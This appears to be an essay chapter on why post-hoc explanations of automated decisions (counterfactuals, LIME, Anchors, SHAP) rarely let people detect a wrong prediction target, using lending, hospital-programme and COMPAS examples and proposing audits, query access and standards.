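*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines when the evidence is strong enough to overturn a person's own decision. It concludes that standard explanations don't provide strong enough evidence, even if nobody disputes the objective.

In Freiesleben and colleagues' set-up, a decision-maker wants to know a hidden fact, Y, about a person. For a lender, Y might be whether an applicant will repay. The model estimates the probability of repayment from the applicant's data, and the lender approves the loan if the estimate is above a threshold. The researchers compare this estimate with the true probability, meaning the share of people with the same data who would repay. They then define four levels of error, which the table lists from the strongest grounds for reversing a decision to the weakest.

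| Level | What has gone wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about the person, for example because she would have repaid | Overruling evidence that the model did not consider |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not the one that her correct data warrant | Incorrect data, or disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | Someone with similar data would get a decision that those data do not warrant | A counterfactual or an Anchor, together with a correct intuition |
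| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability is wrong for someone with similar data | LIME, together with a correct intuition |

If the applicant's data are correct, epistemic contestability implies the two weaker levels, because her neighbourhood includes her. The reverse doesn't hold, because an error about a neighbour may leave her own decision unaffected.

Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find faults by comparing explanations with their intuitions. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea under favourable conditions by assuming the intuitions are correct. They trained a decision tree on the German Credit data, which contain records of 1,000 loan applicants classed as good or bad risks. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for 38 more would turn a refusal into an approval.

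If the two requests deserve the same answer, one of the decisions must be wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The lender may have been right to refuse 1,344 and wrong to approve 1,382. This is the reasoning behind the paper's first theorem, that a counterfactual combined with a correct intuition about similar cases proves there is an error somewhere nearby.

They also built an artificial case in which the error lies elsewhere. Each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, the true chance of repayment equals x, and the approval threshold is 0.5. The model wrongly estimates the chance as 2x for values below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest. An applicant at 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is correctly refused. Her counterfactual is an x just above 0.25, where the model starts approving people although only about a quarter of them would repay. The counterfactual reveals a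 real error, which is that the model approves applicants with slightly higher x than hers who should also be refused.

In the German Credit example, Freiesleben and colleagues picked the closest counterfactual among all the refused applicants. They also let the tree grow without limit, so it overfit the training data. It was right on about 68 percent of the held-out cases, while approving everyone would have been right about 70 percent of the time. A much simpler tree trained on the same labels reached 73 percent. The absurd explanation therefore came from a bad model, and changing the objective wouldn't have fixed the problem.

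LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, fits a straight-line formula around one case. Suppose a feature should raise the chance of repayment but LIME gives it a negative weight. The second theorem shows that if the line fits closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for somebody nearby. That error need not change a decision. In the artificial case, an applicant with x = 0.6 gets an estimate of 0.8, and LIME correctly shows that a higher x would lower that estimate. Her true chance of repayment is 0.6 and rises with x, so the model has both the number and the direction wrong. But 0.6 and 0.8 are both above the threshold, and the lender rightly approves her and everyone whose x is within 0.1 of hers.

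Anchors are rules under which the model almost always makes the same decision for similar people. In the German data, the simpler tree refused all 83 training applicants who had a certain type of current-account record and wanted a loan for longer than 31.5 months. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this rule with a rule of thumb that the lender should accept people with long loans if their savings are in the top categories. Ten applicants fell under both rules. If the rule of thumb is correct, the tree was wrong about those ten, but an applicant with little in savings could still have deserved her refusal. An applicant with savings in the top categories can argue that her refusal was wrong, but she needs only the rule of thumb and the refusal letter to do so, not the Anchor.

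The intuition may also be mistaken in real cases. A lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, even if their applications are otherwise the same.

### Stronger evidence for the same objective

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision and argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to obtain or submit such evidence.

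Models that perform equally well overall can disagree about one person, because developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start training. Suppose developers train 100 such models, and 65 refuse a loan applicant while 35 approve her. If refusal is correct, 35 of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 65 are. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 35 percent chance of being wrong about her. This calculation assumes that her data are accurate and that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used.

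If an applicant can prove that her record is wrong, and the model would approve her with the right figures, she also has a strong case for reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people test a limited number of alternative inputs themselves. Their theorem assumes that the model is otherwise correct, and they point out that a lender could dispute that assumption only by casting doubt on its own system.

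People can also bring evidence that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating could produce drafts or the version history of her essay. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if predictions make the best possible use of the available information, extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Nobody can observe in advance whether a loan applicant will repay, so presenting such evidence is often as close as anyone can get to showing that a decision is wrong about the person.

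In patient A's case, none of this evidence would reveal that the objective is wrong. Her record is accurate, and if the developers retrained the cost model 100 times, the new models would probably also predict, correctly, that she will cost little. Her doctor could write that she is much sicker than her bills suggest and misses appointments because she can't afford them. But if the objective is to predict cost, this letter is further evidence that refusing her was right.

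Freiesleben and colleagues take the decision-maker's aims as given. Their symbol Y stands both for what the decision-maker wants to know and for what the model predicts, so their framework cannot represent a difference between the two. If Y is next year's cost, patient A's refusal can be correct at all four levels. They acknowledge this limit. They accept that people may also challenge a decision-maker's principles, and they note that a decision can be correct by their definitions even when the data behind it reflect discrimination.

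Suppose patient A insists that Y should be illness, because the hospital has always said the programme is for the sickest patients. The decision to refuse her is then wrong by their definitions, and the doctor's letter becomes strong evidence for her. Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and appealing to the hospital's stated principles could work well in a negotiation. But the hospital might give her a place as an exception and keep the formula. The next patient who can't afford care would then get the same score and the same letter, and might not have a doctor who helps.

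Huang and Grote (2026) draw a similar distinction on philosophical grounds in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They define contestability narrowly, as having information that a person can use to demand that an organisation revoke one decision. The choice of what to predict, such as using health costs to represent health needs, falls outside this definition, and they discuss it as part of justifying the model as a whole. The burden of proof also differs, because someone who contests a decision has to find the error herself, while developers and decision-makers have to show that their model is fit for use. By this reasoning, patient A shouldn't have to work out the objective from her letter, because the hospital should already have defended it.

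### When one explanation is enough

A single explanation can be powerful evidence if it names a factor that no acceptable objective would use. Huang and Grote give the example of a job applicant who learns that the employer would have offered him an interview if he had been white. He doesn't need to know what the system predicts, or whether some other factor counted for more. Huang and Grote argue that contestability requires only enough evidence to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision, and this applicant clearly has that much.

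Wachter and colleagues found this kind of dependence in a small neural network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. For each of five students, they computed which changes to the inputs would have made the network predict an average grade. One black student with an exam score of 28 would have needed a score of 33.5 and would also have had to be white. The other black student would also have had to be white, while the three white students would have needed only a different exam score.

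The same network scored all five students, but three of them would have seen no sign that it used race. A counterfactual that mentions race shows that the decision depended on it, but the decision may have depended on race even if the counterfactual doesn't mention it. Ruling out discrimination can therefore take many counterfactuals. Huang and Grote describe a model in which being white or being a man would not have helped an applicant, but being a white man would have. With three suspect characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

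Other factors are suspicious only in context. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs and was rejected after personality tests. His case depended on the claim that he would have got an interview with a better test result. Huang and Grote note that he also had to show that his disorder caused the poor result and that the disorder had little bearing on how well he would do the work. Reports from his previous jobs helped him show that he could do the work well. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual explanation but have no such reports.

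Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask a model several questions of their own, with a case worker to help them choose. This would have helped Behm, who might not have thought to ask about the personality test. Patient A could use such questions to reconstruct her programme's entire formula, but she still wouldn't know whether it predicted cost or illness.

Even proof that a system used race may reveal little about its objective. The law-school network predicted first-year grades. Someone could think that objective reasonable and still object strongly to using race to predict grades. The counterfactual shows that something in the system is unacceptable, but the problem may be its inputs rather than its objective.

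An explanation is more direct evidence about the objective if it names something that affects the proxy but should have no effect on what the decision is for. For example, patient A might have learned from her letter that the programme would have admitted her if her clinic charged twice as much per visit. Higher prices would raise the cost of her care without making her sicker. The letter wouldn't be conclusive, because a model that predicts illness might conceivably use prices too if expensive clinics attracted sicker patients. But it would give her a very good reason to demand to know what the score predicts.

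## Telling a true account of the decision from a convenient one

Patient A can follow up a clue only if the hospital includes it in her letter. The hospital could send either of two true statements, one about 7 conditions or one about $6,250 of spending, but only the second hints at a cost objective. Someone at the hospital or its software vendor chooses which statement she gets, perhaps without realizing they are making a choice.

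### How the choice of scale removes a clue

Barocas and colleagues report that the usual way to compare a chronic condition with a thousand dollars is to divide each change by how much that factor typically varies between people. Suppose the hospital does this and lets only one factor change at a time. If the typical spread of chronic conditions is 2, 2 extra conditions count as a distance of 1.0. The distance for an extra $2,250 depends on the typical spread of spending.

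| Typical spread of spending | Distance to 7 conditions | Distance to $6,250 of spending | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 | 2.25 ÷ 3 = 0.75 | Too little spending |
| $2,000 | 2 ÷ 2 = 1.0 | 2.25 ÷ 2 = 1.125 | Too few conditions |

Both spreads may be correct. Spending might typically vary by $3,000 among everyone the hospital treats and by $2,000 among people who apply to the programme. An analyst could use the applicants because they seem the more relevant group, and patient A's letter would then mention her conditions. The letter would no longer contain the clue, even though nobody had lied to her or tried to hide anything. Barocas and colleagues describe the same problem in lending. A year in the same job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two could give the same applicant different reasons.

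Patient A's programme uses only two factors, but most systems use many more. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied a common type of model to the German Credit data, which have 20 features, and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the counterfactuals that ten methods returned for a single applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and they vary widely.

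An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the system did. A *rationalization* is unfaithful, because it gives an acceptable-sounding reason that didn't drive the decision. In an example from *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025), a bank cites "employment stability" although its model doesn't use it. In another of the paper's examples, a bank tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for a smaller amount. It deliberately leaves out that it would also have approved the loan if she were a man. The bank's explanation is faithful, so she won't find the problem by checking whether it is true.

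Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation was better by the provider's own criterion. By this definition, the analyst who used the applicants' spread did not cherry-pick, provided he chose the group before seeing which reason it produced.

### Four hidden assumptions

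Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind counterfactuals and principal reasons, which people easily overlook.

1. *A change in the data corresponds to something a person can do.* An applicant who hears that her income is too low may take a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment and may get her refused again.
2. *The data alone show how to compare different factors.* This is the assumption behind the choice of scale. What matters to an applicant is the money, time or effort that a change would cost her, and this differs from person to person.
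3. *The decision is separate from the rest of her life.* If a new job comes with much better health insurance, she probably shouldn't turn it down just because a lender told her to stay longer in her old one.
4. *The model doesn't change, rewards steady progress and gives only a yes or a no.* A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have spent five. Lenders also retrain their models, and they set interest rates as well as approving loans.

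When one of these assumptions fails, the deployer must use its own judgement and may favour itself. For example, a lender has to choose which interest rate its advice should lead the applicant to, and it could choose the most profitable one. Barocas and colleagues think deployers should at least have to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest considering a fiduciary duty, which would require a lender to explain its decisions in the applicant's interest.

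Giving people more explanations of each decision would leave the deployer less room to pick a convenient one. Wachter and colleagues noted that a varied set of counterfactuals may help people more than the closest one. But Barocas and colleagues warn that someone could reconstruct the model from enough counterfactuals. Companies will therefore probably resist providing that many.

### The objection to explanations built around recourse

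Many researchers keep only the counterfactuals that a person can act on. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue against treating this as the ethical ideal. They imagine a 65-year-old whom a bank refuses a loan mainly because of age. The bank could say that the applicant would have got the loan if 5 to 10 years younger, or with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income a year. Nobody can act on the statement about age, but it gives the main reason for the refusal and perhaps grounds for a legal challenge. The statement about debt and income is useful advice, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would rather call a recommendation than an explanation.

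They also share Selbst and Barocas's worry that recourse shifts responsibility to the people affected. In their deliberately silly example, a fire spreads through a block of flats because the landlord broke fire regulations by using flammable materials. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that the fire wouldn't have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls instead.

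The worry about hidden reasons doesn't apply to Patient A. She can't decide to have two more chronic conditions, but she could in principle spend more on care. A hospital that told her only about changes she could act on would therefore have to include the statement about spending, which is the one that reveals the objective. This kind of filtering hides evidence about the objective when the evidence involves something people can't change, such as their age.

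Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare the search for a suitable counterfactual to p-hacking, in which scientists adjust an analysis until it gives a publishable result. They want developers to register their method and its assumptions in advance, then keep to them even when the explanations are unwelcome. They would also require an explanation aimed at understanding for every decision, with recourse advice optional. Such an explanation could mention impossible changes, like being younger, if the model treats age like any other number.

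They consider the objection that all the counterfactuals are true, so none of them is *the* reason. They reply that some factors matter more than others, and that an explanation should give the core reasons. But they admit that they don't know how to build a method that reliably finds these reasons, and that counterfactuals may be the wrong tool. Bordt and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that for a complicated model there is no mathematically unique way to say how much each factor counted.

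### Cooperative and adversarial settings

Bordt and colleagues distinguish two settings in which people ask for explanations. In a *cooperative* setting, everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug a model or a company builds a tool for detecting skin cancer with the doctors who will use it. If ten methods give ten different explanations, the team can learn something from each. In an *adversarial* setting, the parties' interests conflict. A bank that expects a rejected applicant to challenge its decision has no incentive to give her the explanation that would help her most.

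This distinction partly reconciles the two views of what explanations do. The researchers who found the odd role of asthma in the pneumonia model were looking for faults and could examine the model as they liked. Patient A sees only one statement, which the hospital chose. Bordt and colleagues add that people learn to trust an expert whose explanations keep proving right, which gives the expert a reason to be honest. But a loan refusal is often a single exchange, so the bank has little reputation to lose with that applicant.

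They criticize *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate method produces after a model has made its decision. They list four things the provider is free to choose.

The party explaining a decision can choose which explanation method to use. Bordt and colleagues applied four feature attribution methods to one person's result from a model that predicts income. One method attributed much of the result to the person's age, while another ranked capital gains first.

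It can choose the method's *parameters*. For example, LIME's result depends on how large a neighbourhood it examines around the person and how many points it samples there.

It can choose the *model*, since different models are often about equally accurate. On the German Credit data, one type of model was 76 percent accurate and another 74 percent. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked under the more accurate model also worked under the other. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence use the term "X-hacking" for the risk that users will pick whichever accurate model gives the reasons they want, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. The centre wants developers to disclose the full range of models they searched as well as the result.

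With many methods, it can also choose the *reference data*, the group the method compares the person with. In patient A's programme, each condition is worth 1 point and each thousand dollars of spending is worth 0.8. If the hospital compares her with admitted patients who average 7 conditions and $4,000 of spending, their average score is 10.2 points, and her whole shortfall of 2 points comes from her conditions. If it compares her with those who average 5 conditions and $6,500, their average score is also 10.2, but the whole shortfall comes from her spending.

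Researchers have shown that a dishonest developer can deliberately build a model that misleads explanation tools. Bordt and colleagues argue that a deployer can get a convenient explanation without doing this, through the ordinary choices involved in producing one.

In one experiment that bears directly on the objective, they trained a model to classify breast tumours from cell measurements, and it was right 96 percent of the time. A model of the same type trained on random labels was right 36 percent of the time. In the examples they show, the feature attributions for the two models are hard to tell apart. Someone reading these explanations could struggle to tell whether the labels meant anything, let alone whether they were the right ones.

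### Defending decisions made by race or at random

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how often a deployer could find a convenient reason. They used records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial program called COMPAS had scored for their risk of reoffending. The records also include whether each defendant reoffended within two years. They treated 4,937 of the records as public references and another 1,235 as test cases.

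The study compared four systems for sorting the test cases into high and low risk. One used the COMPAS predictions, one sorted people by race, one was always right about who would reoffend, and one decided at random. The race-sorted and random systems labelled the same share of people high-risk as COMPAS did.

A decision counted as defensible if some short reason applied to the defendant, supported the decision and matched the reference records. For example, the reason might be that people with the same charge and number of earlier convictions had reoffended significantly more often than defendants in general. Reasons could mention criminal history and the current charge, but not race, age or sex.

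| System | Defensible, reasons with up to 2 facts | Defensible, reasons with up to 3 facts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.5% | 91.6% |
| Sorted by race | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| Always right | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Random | 83.2% | 83.5% |

In 846 of the 1,235 cases, about 68 percent, there were plausible reasons for calling the defendant either high-risk or low-risk, so a system's owner could have defended either decision. The owner of a system that sorted people by race could have defended 88 percent of its decisions without mentioning race, only about 3 points less than for a system that was never wrong.

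These reasons were true statements about past defendants, but they did not come from the systems' workings. For the race-sorted system, they were all rationalizations. An American lender couldn't lawfully give such reasons, because its notices must name factors it actually considered. But a defendant who could only check a reason against public records would have found nothing wrong with it. The percentages depend on a lenient test that treated each reason as if it were the only one tried, so some reasons would have passed by chance. Zhou and Joachims expect that a dataset with more kinds of information would make even more decisions defensible.

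They then supposed that an auditor could see all the decisions and the reasons for them. One of their measures, *sufficiency*, is the share of people who got the same decision among everyone else who fits the reason given in one case. Averaged over all cases, with up to three facts per reason, the score was 0.67 for both COMPAS and the system that was always right, and 0.62 for the race-sorted one. An auditor couldn't conclude much from 0.62, because the reasons might be dishonest or just too short to capture what an honest system does. Zhou and Joachims found no natural threshold that would separate the two.

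Comparing possible reasons was much more revealing. When Zhou and Joachims allowed the reasons to mention race, the race-sorted system's sufficiency rose from 0.62 to 0.92, and the share of its decisions that had a supporting reason rose from 88 to 99 percent. Sufficiency for the other three systems rose by less than 0.02. A small rise proves little, because more detailed reasons tend to fit fewer people and so have fewer chances to conflict.

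An auditor could make this comparison without any explanation from the deployer, using the decisions and the facts of each case, but would have to think of testing race. Zhou and Joachims conclude that examining many decisions from outside may be a better way to judge a whole system than relying on its owner's explanations, although explanations given in good faith can still help individuals. The method is limited in patient A's case. It could show that admissions to her programme closely follow spending, but they would also do so in the free-care town.

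### Would a simpler model help?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called on developers to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read directly instead. Bordt and colleagues expected in 2022 that much of their criticism wouldn't apply to such models, but they knew of no research that had tested these models in adversarial settings.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give a mathematical argument for simplicity. They start with all the models a developer might have used that give the person the decision she received, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if the remaining set is less complex than the original, by a standard measure of how many different patterns a set of models can fit.

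Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals fail this test if the model could be any smooth function. If the score from a bank's model can change arbitrarily fast, someone who learns that £45,000 would get them a loan can't infer what would happen at £44,000 or £46,000. Counterfactuals become informative if the developer guarantees a limit on how fast the score can change. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, fails for decision trees in general but passes for shallow ones. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds for everyone with similar data. Günther and colleagues call current explanations of single decisions meaningless without a guarantee of this kind, and they find it hard to imagine that such explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act.

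A counterfactual can be uninformative in the paper's sense and still prove to one applicant that her race changed the decision, so "meaningless" is too strong for some purposes. The paper's result is mainly a warning against drawing conclusions about the rest of the model.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the even broader claim that post-hoc explanations can't support genuine contestation, because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. This seems right for explanations that roughly approximate a complicated model, but less so for counterfactuals, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it on the changed data.

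A simple model wouldn't by itself help patient A. Her programme's formula is about as simple as a model can be, and the hospital could still choose which of two true reasons to give. Publishing the formula would remove that choice, but it wouldn't reveal the label.

### Would a prescribed method help?

Regulators could also prevent deployers from choosing among explanations by telling them exactly how to produce one. Hinns and colleagues tested how well an auditor could check whether a provider had followed its stated procedure. Using census data, they simulated a provider that had ten candidate explanations for each person and avoided those involving sex, marital status or family relationship.

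When this provider claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, an auditor could see that it sometimes hadn't by repeating the procedure on ten cases. The auditor found no discrepancies in the same ten cases when the provider claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, because so many candidates tied. With 100 cases, the auditor would have found 8 discrepancies.

Scoring the quality of explanations didn't work well either. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, explanations that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than explanations that could use any feature, so a selective provider can look better than an open one. Even if an auditor reproduces every explanation exactly, she learns only that the stated procedure could have produced them. The provider may have tried other settings without disclosing them.

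Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend common standards for each sector, covering the types of model, the explanation method, the criterion for ranking explanations and the reporting. Where a method uses random numbers, the standards should fix them in advance. This would stop a hospital from choosing whichever scale suits it. But a standard that required the applicants' spread as the scale would remove the clue about spending from every such letter, which could make things worse for patient A. A rule requiring a separate statement for each factor would serve her better.

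Cryptography can enforce a prescribed method without making a company publish its model. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a bank first commits to one model by publishing a kind of digital seal. With each LIME explanation, the bank sends a proof that the agreed method produced it from the sealed model. The customer also contributes a random number to the sampling, so the bank can't pick convenient points. In tests with neural networks and the standard version of LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

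The resources needed to produce the proof are no longer a serious obstacle, at least for models like the ones Yadav and colleagues tested. But the proof shows only that the bank followed the method, and it would be equally valid for a model with the wrong objective.

A regulator also cannot simply require every explanation to pass a test of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such tests disagree with one another because their results depend on what the explanation is taken to claim about the model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), a white paper from Germany's federal office for information security (BSI), questions whether post-hoc methods are reliable enough for assessing AI products or protecting consumers.

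### Would access to the model help?

An examiner with *query access* can submit the details of invented people to a system and see what it decides about them. Bordt and colleagues argue that this access makes the provider's explanations redundant. The examiner needs it to check that an explanation matches the model, and once she has it, she can test for discrimination herself, using cases the provider didn't choose.

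Letting an examiner query the system is probably the most useful of the replies for someone who suspects a wrong objective. She could submit records for two patients with the same conditions but different spending, and she would find the effect of spending regardless of what the letters mentioned. Bordt and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know how many legal questions query access can answer. Even with the source code and training data, an examiner would need a lot of staff and money to follow all of a large team's choices.

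### Checks and what each would detect

Patient A can start by asking the hospital for the smallest change in each factor that would have got her admitted, with everything else unchanged. The answer would be two short sentences, one of which would mention spending. If the hospital refuses, she can ask how and when it chose the reason it gave her. A regulator with the power to demand documents or test the model can go further.

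One check needs only a few decision letters and the deployer's description of its model. Suppose a lender says its model adds up points, with a fixed number for every extra thousand of income. The lender writes to one applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan, and to another that a lower income would have. In such a model, extra income always moves the score in the same direction, so either a letter or the lender's description is wrong. Hinns and colleagues prove a general version of this argument.

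None of these checks reveals which outcome the developers trained the model to predict, so the question about the label still needs a direct answer.

| Check | What it requires | What it would detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the reason with the system's inputs | A list of the inputs | A reason the system couldn't have used | A true but selective reason |
| Run the model on the changed data in the letter | One query | A false counterfactual | Other true counterfactuals |
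| Ask for the smallest change in each factor | The deployer's cooperation or query access | A revealing factor that the letter left out | Factors that matter only in combination |
| Ask when the deployer fixed its method, scale and reference data | Dated documents | A choice made after seeing the results | A poor method chosen in advance |
| Repeat the stated procedure on many cases | The model, the code and any random numbers used | Explanations that break the stated criterion | Trials that the deployer never disclosed |
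| Repeat it with other reasonable settings | The same | A reason that depends on an arbitrary choice | Which reason mattered most |
| Compare letters with the claimed type of model | Several letters | A false description of the model or a false letter | Selective reasons that fit the description |
| Verify a cryptographic proof | A model sealed in advance and an agreed method | A swapped model or a departure from the method | Faults in the method itself |
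| Test whether a suspected factor fits the decisions better | Many decisions and the facts of each case | Decisions that closely follow that factor | Factors that nobody recorded or thought to try |

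## Judging whether the reasons serve the purpose of the decision

Suppose the hospital passes all these checks. Patient A has the complete formula and an honest letter, and she knows the programme is for the sickest patients. She still has to judge whether adding up chronic conditions and past spending is a good way to find those patients. Most people would ask whether each factor makes sense. People with more conditions are usually sicker, and so are people who spend more on care, so she would probably decide the formula is reasonable.

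### The step that intuition supplies

Selbst and Barocas argue that people who judge a model by its explanation nearly always rely on intuition in this way, usually without acknowledging it. An explanation describes the rules, but judging whether they are good or bad takes something more. American bank regulators have also relied on intuition, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve advised banks to have experts check that a model's results made intuitive sense.

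A model is *inscrutable* if its rules are so numerous and entangled that nobody can follow them. It is *nonintuitive* if people can follow the rules but can't see why they should work. Simplifying a model helps only with the first problem. Pauline Kim, for example, cites a study in which employees who had installed a web browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An employer could score applicants on this one fact, and everyone would understand the rule without knowing why it predicts how long people stay. An executive at the company suggested that installing a browser is a sign that someone makes informed, active choices. That is plausible, but it is easy to invent other explanations that fit just as well.

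Selbst and Barocas don't want to abandon intuition. People know a great deal about the world that isn't in any training data, and social scientists routinely distrust a measure that depends on things that seem irrelevant. But intuition can also lead people to reject a sound pattern because it is unfamiliar, or to accept a false one because it fits what they already believe.

In a well-known demonstration, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a model that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs, and found that it relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. Snow is obviously not part of a wolf, and one can easily suppose that photographers tend to find wolves in snowy places. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal appeared in the snow and had to look it up. They concluded that the story would have been equally convincing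 with the animals swapped.

They worry mainly that people will reject valid patterns, since much of the value of machine learning lies in finding patterns nobody would have guessed. For someone trying to detect a wrong objective, the greater danger is accepting a bad rule because it seems sensible. Both factors in patient A's formula are familiar, and both count in the direction she would expect.

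### What the pneumonia model got wrong

The best example in favor of explanations is still the pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues examined. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, and anyone who knows a little about the two diseases would expect the opposite.

The pattern was real, because these patients had received faster treatment. The hospital would have treated new asthma patients just as quickly, so the pattern would probably have appeared in held-out test cases too. Selbst and Barocas class the mistake as overfitting, which doesn't seem quite right, because overfitting usually means that a model has learned quirks of its training cases that don't recur in new ones.

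The error was in the label, which recorded how patients fared with treatment rather than how they would have fared without it. If doctors had trusted the scores, they might have withheld the treatment that had made asthma patients' scores low. People found this misspecified objective by reading an explanation.

They could do so partly because the factor, by luck, was asthma. Doctors know what asthma is and which way it should affect the prediction. They could also find out how the hospital had treated these patients, which the model had not taken into account. Selbst and Barocas ask what would have happened if the model had depended on skin cancer instead. A doctor would have found that strange, but couldn't have said whether the link was an accident of the records or a real discovery.

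Caruana and colleagues were also reading the whole model. They concluded that a model should be simple enough for experts to check the relationships in it against what they know. A patient without asthma who received only the main reasons for her own score might never have thought about asthma. A patient with asthma could have seen the clue if the hospital had listed it among her reasons, but she would then have needed the confidence to conclude that the hospital had made a mistake, and not that her asthma was somehow protecting her.

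The asthma error was also easier to notice because asthma counted in the wrong direction. In patient A's programme, the factors count in the right direction, but the amount is wrong. A thousand dollars of spending adds 0.8 points for everyone, although it indicates much more illness in someone who can barely afford care. To notice this from the formula, a reader would need a sense of how many points the spending should add, and hardly anyone has one.

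### Thirty-nine points for moving house

Selbst and Barocas quote a real credit scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than 6 months got 39 points, those who had lived there for 6 to 17 months got 30, and those who had lived there for 18 to 41 months got 27. Longer-term residents needed at least seven and a half years at their address to get 39 points.

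A lender has good reason to prefer people who have been settled for a long time, but it is hard to see why someone who has just moved should score equally well. A tenant in her fifth month could lose nine points by waiting two months to apply. If another applicant had lived in the same place for two years and just missed the cut-off, the lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had moved last month.

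Selbst and Barocas use this score to show how hard such rules are to explain. A simple explanation would be incomplete, and a complete one would overwhelm most applicants. Even a reader who has all the numbers can't tell whether the rule is wrong, because several quite different histories could have produced it.

- People who have just moved may have just passed a landlord's or mortgage lender's checks, which would make them good risks. The rule would then be sound.
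- The lender's staff may once have distrusted newcomers and lent only to those with excellent finances. The newcomers in the records would then have repaid unusually well, and the rule would fail once the lender applied it to ordinary newcomers. This would be much like the mistake about asthma.
- The records may have contained very few newcomers, so that the 39 points are an accident.
- The score may predict profit instead of repayment, and people who have just moved may borrow more because they have a home to furnish.

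Only the last of these possibilities concerns what the lender wanted to predict, and nothing in the points distinguishes it from the others. To tell them apart, someone would have to look at the lender's records and ask the people who built the score.

Courts and companies still have to decide what to do with rules that nobody can explain. Researchers who inspect a model for mistakes tend to remove the rules that are obviously wrong and leave the rest. In discrimination cases, Kim, like James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, would instead presume that a model is unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and nobody can sensibly explain why its factors matter. Selbst and Barocas object that both approaches set a default for rules nobody can explain, and neither gives people the tools to evaluate those rules.

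Requiring every factor to make intuitive sense wouldn't solve the problem of wrong objectives either. Selbst and Barocas note that modern credit scores mostly use factors with an obvious connection to default, such as past payments, probably because American law makes lenders give reasons. Such factors are easier to accept, but a lender could also use them to predict profit.

Judging the target before the factors is more useful. Under American employment law, a hiring test should have a "manifest relationship" to the job. Selbst and Barocas point out that a model can have such a relationship even if none of its individual factors does, as long as it accurately predicts something clearly relevant to the job. In patient A's programme, each factor is obviously connected to illness, but the target is wrong.

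### Records of how the builders chose

Knowing why the builders chose the target helps in judging it. Selbst and Barocas want evaluators to understand the values and constraints behind a project, how these shaped the model, and how the organisation uses the results. Some of the questions this raises have little to do with the model. For example, a predatory lender could use an accurate forecast of default to find people in neglected areas who would accept a higher interest rate than their risk warrants, and people can object to that use without inspecting the forecast.

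They illustrate the value of development records with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender uses social media data in its credit score, the score disadvantages black applicants, and some of them sue. Their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness, and she can answer only that the data show a connection. If the court insists on an intuitive link, the lender loses. But the records might show that her team had compared two versions of the model, and that the one with social media data had the *smaller* racial gap. They might also show that more intuitive factors would have worked equally well but were too expensive to measure. Selbst and Barocas don't think either reason automatically excuses the lender, but they want the court to consider both. (The lawsuit depends on a claim of disparate impact, which the CFPB's 2026 rule has since removed from its credit regulation.)

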